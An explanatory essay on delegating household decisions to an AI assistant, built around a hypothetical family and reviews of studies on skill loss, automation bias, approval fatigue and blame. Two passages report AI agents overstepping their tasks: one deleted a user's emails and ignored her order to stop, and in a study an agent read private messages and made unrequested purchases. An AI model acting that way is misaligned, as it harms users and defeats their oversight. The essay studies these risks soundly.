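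People may also be satisfied with a small say. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people refused algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly adjust the result. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* describes a study in which 62% of retirees preferred a retirement plan whose adviser consulted them to one that paid better but offered no special consultation. A butler that decides almost everything might still satisfy Gwen's wish for control by showing her its shopping list and letting her swap the yoghurt, because her formal authority would feel like real authority.

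### When people distrust an algorithm

Psychologists have found two opposite reactions to algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. This is known as *algorithm aversion*. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described *algorithm appreciation*, in which people follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

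*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation as both real and dependent on context. Experts in a field tend to be more averse than other people. Aversion can lead people to reject good advice, and appreciation can lead them to follow bad advice against their own better judgement. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), aversion is more likely when people expect perfect predictions, the task seems subjective or emotional, the decision is risky, or they can't understand how the algorithm works.

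If so, Gwen should be relaxed about groceries and wary about Martin. But aversion often begins with a visible mistake. She would notice the same evening if the butler forgot the milk, but she might never notice a fund that charged half a percentage point too much. So her distrust is easiest to trigger on tasks where mistakes cost little. At step 6, where mistakes are expensive, she may see nothing to distrust.

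People are also less willing to let a machine act for them than to let it advise them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people in the United States and Britain three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Participants then chose advisers for new, hypothetical tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

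This caution would not have protected Gwen at step 7, where the butler only advises. More encouragingly, Park and colleagues also found that participants choosing whom to ask about a dilemma most often (40%) picked the adviser that argued from the participants' own values but reached the opposite conclusion. Unlike Gwen, who wanted an answer, at least some of them seem to have wanted an adviser to test their thinking.

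### Why the line moves

Suppose Gwen has drawn a sensible line after step 3. Several things could move it, even if the butler never asks for more.

She compares each new step with the house as it is now, which already includes the earlier steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step brings her a benefit of 3, and that the discomfort of a change is the square of the number of steps she takes at once. She would refuse all seven steps together, because the benefit would be 21 and the discomfort 49. But she accepts all seven when they come one at a time, because each brings a benefit of 3 and a discomfort of only 1. The example assumes that she gets used to each step before the next and that big changes are disproportionately uncomfortable.

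Whether going slowly was good for Gwen depends on why she was uncomfortable. If delegating was only unfamiliar, going slowly helped her get past a discomfort she had no good reason to feel. If the discomfort reflected a rough estimate of what she stood to lose, such as knowing her own accounts, then going slowly removed the warning without preventing the loss.

Good results also build trust, which was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to hand over in Wheeler and colleagues' survey. A long run of correct grocery orders is good evidence that the butler can order groceries, but poor evidence that it can choose investments, where even a bad choice can do well for a few years. The survey gives some reason to think that people notice the difference, because having used AI for a particular task predicted how much they wanted to hand over, while their general attitude to AI did not.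 The effect of earlier use was modest, less than a fifth of the gap between travel and mental health, but this estimate held trust constant, so it leaves out whatever experience contributes by building trust.

Permissions also tend to accumulate. The butler has a reason to ask when it needs more access, but nothing prompts Gwen to revoke access it no longer needs. She set the $150 limit in the second month and has had no reason to think about it since. The claim that permissions accumulate is an inference from how such settings usually work, and none of the studies above measured how often people review them.

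Each task also gives the butler information it can use for the next. Once it has information on what the family eats, where they go and which bills they pay, it has most of what it needs to draw up a budget. Step 6 therefore takes away little more of their privacy, and the butler's advice will probably be better than that of an adviser who starts with nothing. Gwen may also feel pressure to delegate more once her colleagues and neighbours have butlers too.

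There is little direct evidence that people delegate more as they gain experience, and the best of it comes from programmers. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, shows that experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve each action in advance.

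Part of this change may come from people adjusting a default setting that requires approval for every action. People who disliked the agent had probably also stopped using it, so the remaining experienced users would be the more trusting ones. And Gwen has no test for her pension comparable to a programmer running code to see whether it works.

The Comet data show a different kind of change. Travel and entertainment made up a smaller share of all requests than of users' first requests, while productivity, learning and career tasks made up a larger share. Yang and colleagues describe this as a move towards more cognitive work, but warn that their data cover only a short period. Heavy users also account for a larger share of all requests than of first requests, so the difference could appear even if nobody changed their habits. Wheeler and colleagues call for studies that follow the same users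 over time. Testing Gwen's story would take several years of such data.

### Is it a slippery slope?

The butler story can sound like an argument against delegating even the grocery list, because if Gwen takes step 1, she will end up at step 7. People use the term "slippery slope" for several arguments of this sort, and each needs a separate answer.

One faulty argument relies on vague boundaries. Raising Gwen's weekly limit from $150 to $151 cannot turn harmless delegation into harmful dependence, and neither can adding another dollar, so after enough increases even $15,000 seems harmless. An alarmist can run the same argument backwards and conclude that $150 is dangerous. Both conclusions are wrong, because two things can differ greatly even when no sharp line separates them. Noon is different from midnight even though no single minute divides day from night. Gwen can know that $150 is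 safe and $15,000 is reckless without knowing where the danger begins. She can also pick a figure in between, as the law picks a voting age, and accept that a slightly different one would have worked equally well.

Another version is a prediction that each step makes the next one likely. This can be a good argument, but only if each step makes the next very likely. Gwen has to take six more steps to get from step 1 to step 7. If she has a 90% chance of taking each one, given that she has taken the one before, her chance of reaching step 7 is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 70% per step, it is about 12%. The pressures described above make further steps more likely, but nobody has measured by how much. The probabilities could rise as trust and data accumulate, or fall as the decisions become more serious. Some people do stop, as Bob Lindsey in Houston did at his bank account.

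Even if a slide were likely, that alone would not be a reason to refuse step 1. Gwen could let the butler count the eggs and decide on the same day never to give it her bank password. That would work only if she still kept to the decision six years later, when the butler had an excellent record and she was tired of paying bills.

A third version concerns Gwen's reasons. At almost every step, she accepts because the butler does the job better and saves her time. If that is enough for ordering food, it is enough for investing, and if the butler is also a better judge of husbands, it is enough for marriage. She needs a further reason to stop, one that applies to the later step and not to the earlier ones. Wheeler and colleagues offered several to respondents who wanted little or no automation, including that they enjoy the task, that a mistake would be too serious, and that the task is too personal.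 Whether or not these are good reasons, they would stop her in different places. She might stop at step 3 if she likes cooking, at step 6 if she fears a serious mistake, or not until she is about to ask about Martin if she thinks some matters are too personal.

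## Skills that fade when a machine does the work

Gwen might also stop because she does not want to lose the ability to do a task herself. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher calls this worry the degeneration argument. He presents it as a dispute between the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who wanted people to do as much as possible without thinking, and the technology writer Nicholas Carr, who believed this would harm their minds.

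### Does saved thought go to better use?

In 1911, Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which are limited in number and should be saved for decisive moments. Danaher turns this into an argument for AI assistants. People have limited mental effort, and whatever they use on trivial matters they cannot use on important ones. Assistants take over trivial matters, so it would be good to delegate more to them. If an assistant compares car insurance for Gwen, she has the evening to spend with Owen or to think about the job in the other city.

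Carr objects in *The Glass Cage* (2014) that this assumes people will still be capable of the important thinking. If unused abilities weaken, Gwen will have time for a hard decision but be less able to make it.

The complaint is much older than computers. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates argues that writing will weaken people's memories and make them seem wise when they are not. Defenders of new technology like to bring up his warning, because writing turned out so well. Danaher gives two reasons why the comparison does not settle the case of AI. Writing and AI assistants may change thinking in quite different ways, and we know how writing turned out but not how AI assistants will. Socrates may also have been right that writing weakens memory, and writing could still have been worth having if people gained more than they lost.

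Danaher thinks this is true of his own budgeting. He finds the task extremely boring and had failed at it several times before his bank offered software that sorts his spending, charts it and suggests savings. He no longer keeps a mental record of what he spends, but he saves more each month. So to make his case, Carr would have to show that decay in one task spreads to other kinds of thinking, or that it damages an ability so valuable that life is much worse without it.

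Carr and others have tried to show that the loss of skill spreads. They argue that the internet has already left people too distracted for serious thought, and that AI will add to the damage. Danaher takes this seriously, but a butler that quietly plans dinner doesn't distract Gwen much. Delegation might even help her think. Danaher cites work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who found that people short of money or time concentrate on the shortage and think less well about other things. In one study, people short of money showed a deficit of as much as 15 IQ points. If the butler relieves some of that pressure, Gwen may have more attention for everything else.

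### How a skill fades

Skills need practice, but many tasks provide very little. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a research review, distinguishes handing over a task from handing over the practice that builds a skill. Gwen loses almost no practice when the butler reorders the milk, but when it plans a dinner around half a cabbage and an ageing yoghurt, she misses a little practice in judging quantities, flavours and time.

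Memory suffers too, because people remember best what they had to work out themselves. Psychologists have known about this "generation effect" since the 1970s. Carr cites an experiment in which Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues asked people to solve a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some used software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and they were faster at first. But those without this help later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better after eight months.

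A person who knows less about a task notices fewer mistakes in it. Gwen used to know roughly what a week's food should cost because she bought it. After six years, an inflated bill might look normal to her. She may not realise that her judgement has got worse, since she would need good judgement to notice.

People who practise with a machine can also pick up its mistakes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students. Some students practised with a simulated AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one kind. When they later worked alone, they misjudged 26% of those cases, compared with 1% for students who had practised without the AI.

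How much skill a person loses depends on the tool. David Krakauer, one of the critics Danaher discusses, compares an abacus with a calculator. Skilled abacus users can calculate just as well without the abacus, because they have learned to picture it. Calculator users gain no such ability. Danaher says his budgeting software has made him more aware of his spending, so in that respect it resembles the abacus. At step 6, Gwen's butler moves her money and tells her only if she asks, so Danaher's good experience is weak evidence about hers.

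### Losing a skill and never learning it

Gwen could cook before she bought the butler. Owen was ten when she bought it, so by the end of the story, at sixteen, he may never have planned a meal or paid a bill.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" for cases like Gwen's, in which someone loses a skill through disuse. In principle, she can simply start practising again, and the loss is fairly easy to detect by comparing her performance now with her performance before. Owen has no earlier performance to compare with, and he would have to learn from the beginning, perhaps from a mother who has forgotten how. In their work on medical education, Yuhe Ke and colleagues use "never-skilling" for cases like his, in which someone never acquires the skill.

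At step 6, Gwen is in Owen's position. She had never had $38,000 to invest, so the butler took away her reason to learn how to choose funds rather than an existing skill.

We need to know whether a study tests the loss of an old skill or the learning of a new one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records mostly show skilled professionals using abilities they already have. These records provide little evidence about whether beginners are acquiring any.

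A drop in performance when someone loses a machine does not prove that the machine has made them less skilled. They may simply miss a useful tool. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues separate these possibilities with the idea of a *residual human state*, which is what a person carries forward after using AI, including skills, habits, biases and confidence. They measure the effect of AI against what would have happened otherwise:

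effect = state after using the AI − state after the same period spent differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gwen scores 60 out of 100 on a test of managing household accounts when she buys the butler. Six years later, she scores 95 with its help and 40 alone. The 55-point gap measures how useful the butler is, not how much it has harmed her. Her unaided score has fallen by 20 points, but if six more years of practice would have raised it to 70, the butler has left her 30 points worse off.

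### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They looked only at examinations done without AI, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025).

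In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop was still associated with the introduction of AI after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients.

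It is much less clear that AI caused the drop, because the study compared two periods and other things changed between them. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

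The later group included more men, and doctors in the study were more likely to find adenomas in men. This difference should have raised the detection rate slightly, so the drop is harder to dismiss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

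| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After both groups stopped using it, neither differed significantly from its starting point, so Pedersen and colleagues found no learning or deskilling.

A small loss is still possible. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards could have been from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The Polish estimate of 31% lower odds falls outside that range, but it was also uncertain and used a different measure. The experienced Norwegians also got no clear benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage.

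*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling in its field. At least two studies are relevant, the Polish one and the Norwegian trial, and their results differ in direction. Both cover months of use, while Gwen has had her butler for six years.

### Students and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI helps or hinders people who are still learning a skill. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. They practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version designed as a tutor, and some had no AI. All the students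 then took an exam without AI.

The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The tutor raised practice marks by more, and its students did about as well in the exam as students who had never used AI. Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so Gwen should not trust her impression that she could still manage alone.

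The 17% fall, now a standard example of AI harming learning, may be due to chance. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data, which covered 2,848 student sessions but only 44 classrooms. Students in one classroom share a teacher, so their results are not independent. Six of the 13 classrooms with the ordinary chatbot also had teachers who taught no other group. The estimated fall was 5.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With methods suited to so few classrooms, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.4 points to a rise of 1.5.

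The gains during practice were robust. The tutor raised practice marks by 36 points but made no detectable difference to exam marks. So the experiment provides good evidence that students can do much better with AI without improving as much on their own, and weaker evidence that using AI makes their unaided work worse. It provides little evidence about lasting knowledge, because students took the exam minutes after practising.

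*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, carried out through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, in which programmers learned less when they had AI help. The 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. According to Anthropic's summary, the gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find out why code fails, the skill a person most needs to catch a machine's mistakes.

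Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of each session and identified six patterns. In three of them, people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking about the code, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. But only 26 people had the assistant, so some patterns include only a handful of people, and the more curious developers may have chosen the patterns with higher scores. The trial also tested a single short session in which everyone was told to work as fast as possible, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up over a month of ordinary work.

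### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied willingness to try as well as ability. In three randomised experiments, they gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of problems, then took it away without warning for the last three. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so skipping showed how easily they gave up.

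| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weaker participants with AI could meet that cutoff by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solving shrank but remained, while the gap in skipping was no longer significant.

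In that experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the group that never had AI. The groups had performed about equally well before the AI was available. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have differed from the others in ways that explain the gap.

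Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people give up. Once people have seen a problem solved in seconds, solving one themselves may feel slower and harder than it used to. And people who never struggle through a problem may not find out that they can. Either could matter for Gwen. If she tries to sort out a wrong electricity bill in year six, the hour it takes may feel unbearable, though she once thought it normal. But the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years.

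Other results are more encouraging. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no harm once participants lost access to the AI, and less educated participants who had used it did slightly better than those who had not. But the follow-up came straight after the main task and did not require people to use the same skill on a new task. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite work by Lira and colleagues in which people wrote better on their own after practising with AI.

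Longer studies are scarce. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses one by Rani and colleagues that followed people for several weeks. Participants' accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over that time, but the study had no group without AI, so it might have declined anyway.

### Kitchens and bank accounts

None of these experiments involved cooking or household money. Danaher describes his own budgeting, but that is one man's experience with software that leaves the decisions to him. Applying the research to Gwen therefore takes some guesswork.

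Her cooking is probably the safer of the two. Like the colonoscopists, she practised for decades before a machine helped her. Even the Polish results, taken at face value, show experts getting somewhat worse rather than losing their skill. She might burn a few dinners, but she would notice and could try again the next day.

Household finance is different because much of it consists of facts that change. By year six, the butler may have switched the electricity supplier twice, renegotiated the insurance and moved savings into funds Gwen has never heard of. Even if she remembered the old accounts perfectly, they would no longer exist. People can have the same trouble when a partner who always handled the money dies or leaves.

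Owen's case is closer to the experiments on students and programmers, and may be the more serious one. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions are worth learning even though calculators exist, because algebra depends on them. Similarly, someone who has never tracked a month's income and spending will struggle to judge whether they can afford a mortgage.

### Which losses matter

Most people have lost some skill, such as long division, without missing it. Danaher proposes that we should probably avoid AI assistance when a task is valuable in itself, the decay of skill is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. Because all three conditions must hold, the principle is very permissive. Gwen's butler brings large benefits at almost every step, so the principle would allow it however much skill she lost.

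His remarks about breakdowns are more useful here. He argues that whether to keep a skill in reserve depends on how likely a person is to need it and how bad it would be to lack it. Let p be the chance in a given year that Gwen has to manage without the butler, L the extra loss she would suffer from being out of practice, and c what she gives up each year to stay in practice. She should keep practising if p × L is greater than c.

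Suppose the butler has a 50% chance each year of spending a week in repair, and that Gwen would spend an extra $150 on takeaways that week. Her expected loss is $75 a year, which hardly justifies cooking every Sunday unless she enjoys it. Suppose also that she has only a 3% chance each year of suddenly having to take over her finances, but would then lose $20,000 through missed payments and badly timed sales. That expected loss is $600 a year. Going through the accounts for two hours every three months would be worth it if doing so prevented that loss and she valued her time at less than $75 an hour.

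The weakness in this calculation is that losing several skills may matter even if losing any one of them is harmless. Danaher judges budgeting a minor part of his life and sees little danger in losing the habit, and he could say the same about cooking, scheduling or paying bills. But Gwen has handed all of these to one machine. If it fails, or if she wants to get rid of it, she will need all those skills at once.

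It also leaves out skills that people value for their own sake. If Gwen likes cooking for Owen, she loses something even if the butler never breaks down. Danaher leaves such judgements partly to the individual and partly to social norms. Gwen may also need to understand her accounts even while the butler is working perfectly, because she has to decide whether to trust it.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues offer a standard that covers this last case. They call dependence *governable* if people can observe it, if it suits the person's role, and if it preserves or develops the abilities that the person still needs. They see no value in independence for its own sake, so someone may depend heavily on AI and still meet the standard. But they do not say which abilities a person needs, so Gwen cannot use the standard alone to decide where to stop.

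The answer depends partly on her responsibilities. She has a mortgage, so she needs to know what she owes, what she owns and how to access it, but she doesn't need to know how to compare phone contracts. She is also responsible for Owen, who needs to learn things she already knows. She might let the butler cook on weekdays and have Owen plan one dinner a week without the butler's help.

Gwen would have to do without the butler from time to time to see how dependent she is, since the students' misplaced optimism suggests that her own impression is a poor guide. She could pay one month's bills by hand each year. If it takes an evening, she can still manage. If she can't find the accounts, she will find out while the butler can still show her where they are.

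## Checking the machine and answering for its mistakes

Paying a month's bills by hand would show Gwen whether she could manage alone, but she has to check the butler's work to know whether it got this week's payments right. Being able to check becomes less reassuring as the butler improves, though people often answer worries about delegation by saying that the owner can always do so. An owner who seems to be checking may also be blamed for errors she had little chance of catching.

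### Why a better machine gets less checking

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem for operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think the machine will do it better than a person, then ask that person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on operator training. People who delegate personal tasks to a machine get no such training.

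*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported two forms of it in a simulated flight task. People with a usually reliable computer aid missed events that the aid didn't mention, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Gwen would make the first kind of error if her car insurance lapsed and she didn't notice because the butler hadn't raised it. She would make the second if, on the butler's advice, she approved a plumber's bill that she remembered paying in cash.

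Suppose the butler asks for 40 approvals a week and is wrong once in 500 requests. Gwen spends 30 seconds on each request. The second column shows what happens if the butler becomes ten times as reliable.

| | Wrong once in 500 | Wrong once in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between errors | 12.5 weeks | 125 weeks |
| Chance of a week without errors | 92% | 99% |
| Chance of 13 weeks without errors | 35% | 90% |
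| Reading time per error | 4 hours 10 minutes | 41 hours 40 minutes |

If Gwen values her time at $30 an hour, reading every request costs her $125 per error with the first butler and $1,250 with the second. Either amount is too much to spend catching the wrong brand of rice, but worth paying to catch a $5,000 payment to a fraudster. However, she has to read the rice requests to find the fraudulent one.

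Rare errors are also harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, which is still five times as often as Gwen's errors occur.

She may still be safer with the better butler. Suppose she catches half of the first butler's errors and only a tenth of the second's. About two errors a year get past her with the first, and about one every three years with the second. The machine's improvement can easily outweigh the decline in her checking, but by then almost all her protection comes from the machine. The example assumes that errors occur at random. A bad software update could cause a dozen in one week, after she has spent two years losing the habit of checking.

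### Approving by habit

Programmers who use Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone does not prove the programmers are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe. In the example above, Gwen should approve 99.8% of the requests.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more revealing. According to Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic used these figures to support making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the result. If Gwen caught errors at the same rate as the people in the test, she would catch one about every 92 weeks.

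However, users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the agent's *plans*. A plan describes a whole piece of work, so plans are fewer and each matters more. People seem able to review an agent's work when it asks them a few substantial questions.

Frequent approval requests can also lead people to stop reviewing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

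A butler might take Gwen's clicks as proof of her wishes and ask her less often, when she may have clicked only because she was tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about AI agents and files, of which 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had switched off all requests because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Another 31 reports involved requests that showed a technical command but not what it would do to the user's files. Similarly, a request such as "Renew policy 4471-B?" would not show Gwen what she was agreeing to.

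In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

- One group had to approve every action, and approved 40% of those that went too far.
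- For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven, and participants approved 46% of them.
- A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions that went too far, they approved 67%.

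All three groups reported a high degree of control. Some of the actions they approved were harmless, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed. No real money was at stake, and Yan recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment. But more than a third of the agent's actions went too far, which should have made it easier to stay alert than it would be with a reliable agent.

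An agent may also fail to ask for permission. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop. An instruction protects the user less than a setting that makes the action impossible.

### Cognitive surrender

Gwen also asks the butler for answers, and she risks no longer forming her own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that its judgement replaces one's own. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, for a limited part of a task.

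In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles that suggest a wrong answer at first glance. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

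People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles and adopted about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure exaggerates the surrender, because more than half the people working alone also got the puzzles wrong, and many had presumably fallen for the same tempting answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people averaged about 51%, slightly better than they did alone. With a butler that is wrong once in 500 times, adopting every answer would usually be sensible, and Gwen would have so few bad experiences that it would be hard to use them to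 argue against surrender.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among all participants who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit correctly answered 12% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 20% for those without it. Gwen, who answers the butler between patients, is closer to the group with the time limit.

### What makes people check

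Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still adopted most of the wrong answers. Their conditions are also hard to reproduce at home, where Gwen may not learn for years that an investment was a poor choice.

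Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to swap ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, much as the butler does at step 3. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. They worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard. Participants most disliked the most effective designs, so a company that wants satisfied customers has little reason to offer them.

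Deciding first can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Deciding first therefore suits questions Gwen knows something useful about, such as whether Owen would cope with a new school, but would help little with her choice of electricity tariff.

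Airport security uses a third method, inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The butler could similarly plant one false request a week, such as a bill from a company Gwen has never used, and tell her if she approved it. That would make errors about thirteen times as common as in the example and give her the quick feedback she otherwise lacks. It would also take time, and she might learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

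A second program could also review the routine requests for her, since the classifier in Anthropic's test caught far more than people did. The second program should come from a different supplier if possible, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistake.

### Answerable, liable and at fault

Some errors will still get through. Suppose Gwen approves a payment without reading it, and the butler sends $900 to someone posing as her roofer. People might say she is responsible but mean different things by it.

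Someone is *answerable* if they owe others an explanation and an effort to put things right. They are *liable* if the law requires them to bear the cost. They are *at fault* if they did something wrong or failed to take care they could reasonably have taken.

Owing an apology, being at fault and being legally liable often don't go together. If the butler sends Carys a tactless message about her divorce, Gwen should apologise, because the butler wrote in her name. But she may not be at fault if it had never done anything similar, and nobody would sue her. If the butler orders forty kilograms of rice within its spending limit, she may be liable for the price without being at fault. If she ignores three warnings that it is neglecting Owen's school letters, she is at fault even if no law applies.

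A person is usually considered morally responsible for an outcome only if their actions contributed to it and they understood the situation well enough, according to Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) in *Don't blame me*. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, while people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

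An "approve" button resembles the single option if Gwen has no realistic alternative. The seller could make her feel more responsible by adding a second supplier that nobody would choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and don't consider them a basis for holding a person responsible. However, their experiment measured how responsible people felt, and people can feel more or less responsible than they are.

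Gwen could hardly have spotted the false roofer on a busy shift, but she may still be at fault, because she chose an arrangement that required 2,080 approvals a year and knew she wasn't reading them. Whether that was careless depends on what else she could have done. If the butler offered a cap on payments to new recipients and she never set one, she passed up a reasonable precaution. If the seller made approving lists the only safeguard, more of the fault belongs to the seller.

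### Blaming the person nearest the machine

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often misplace the blame when a complex system fails. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for the failure despite having had little control over the system, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

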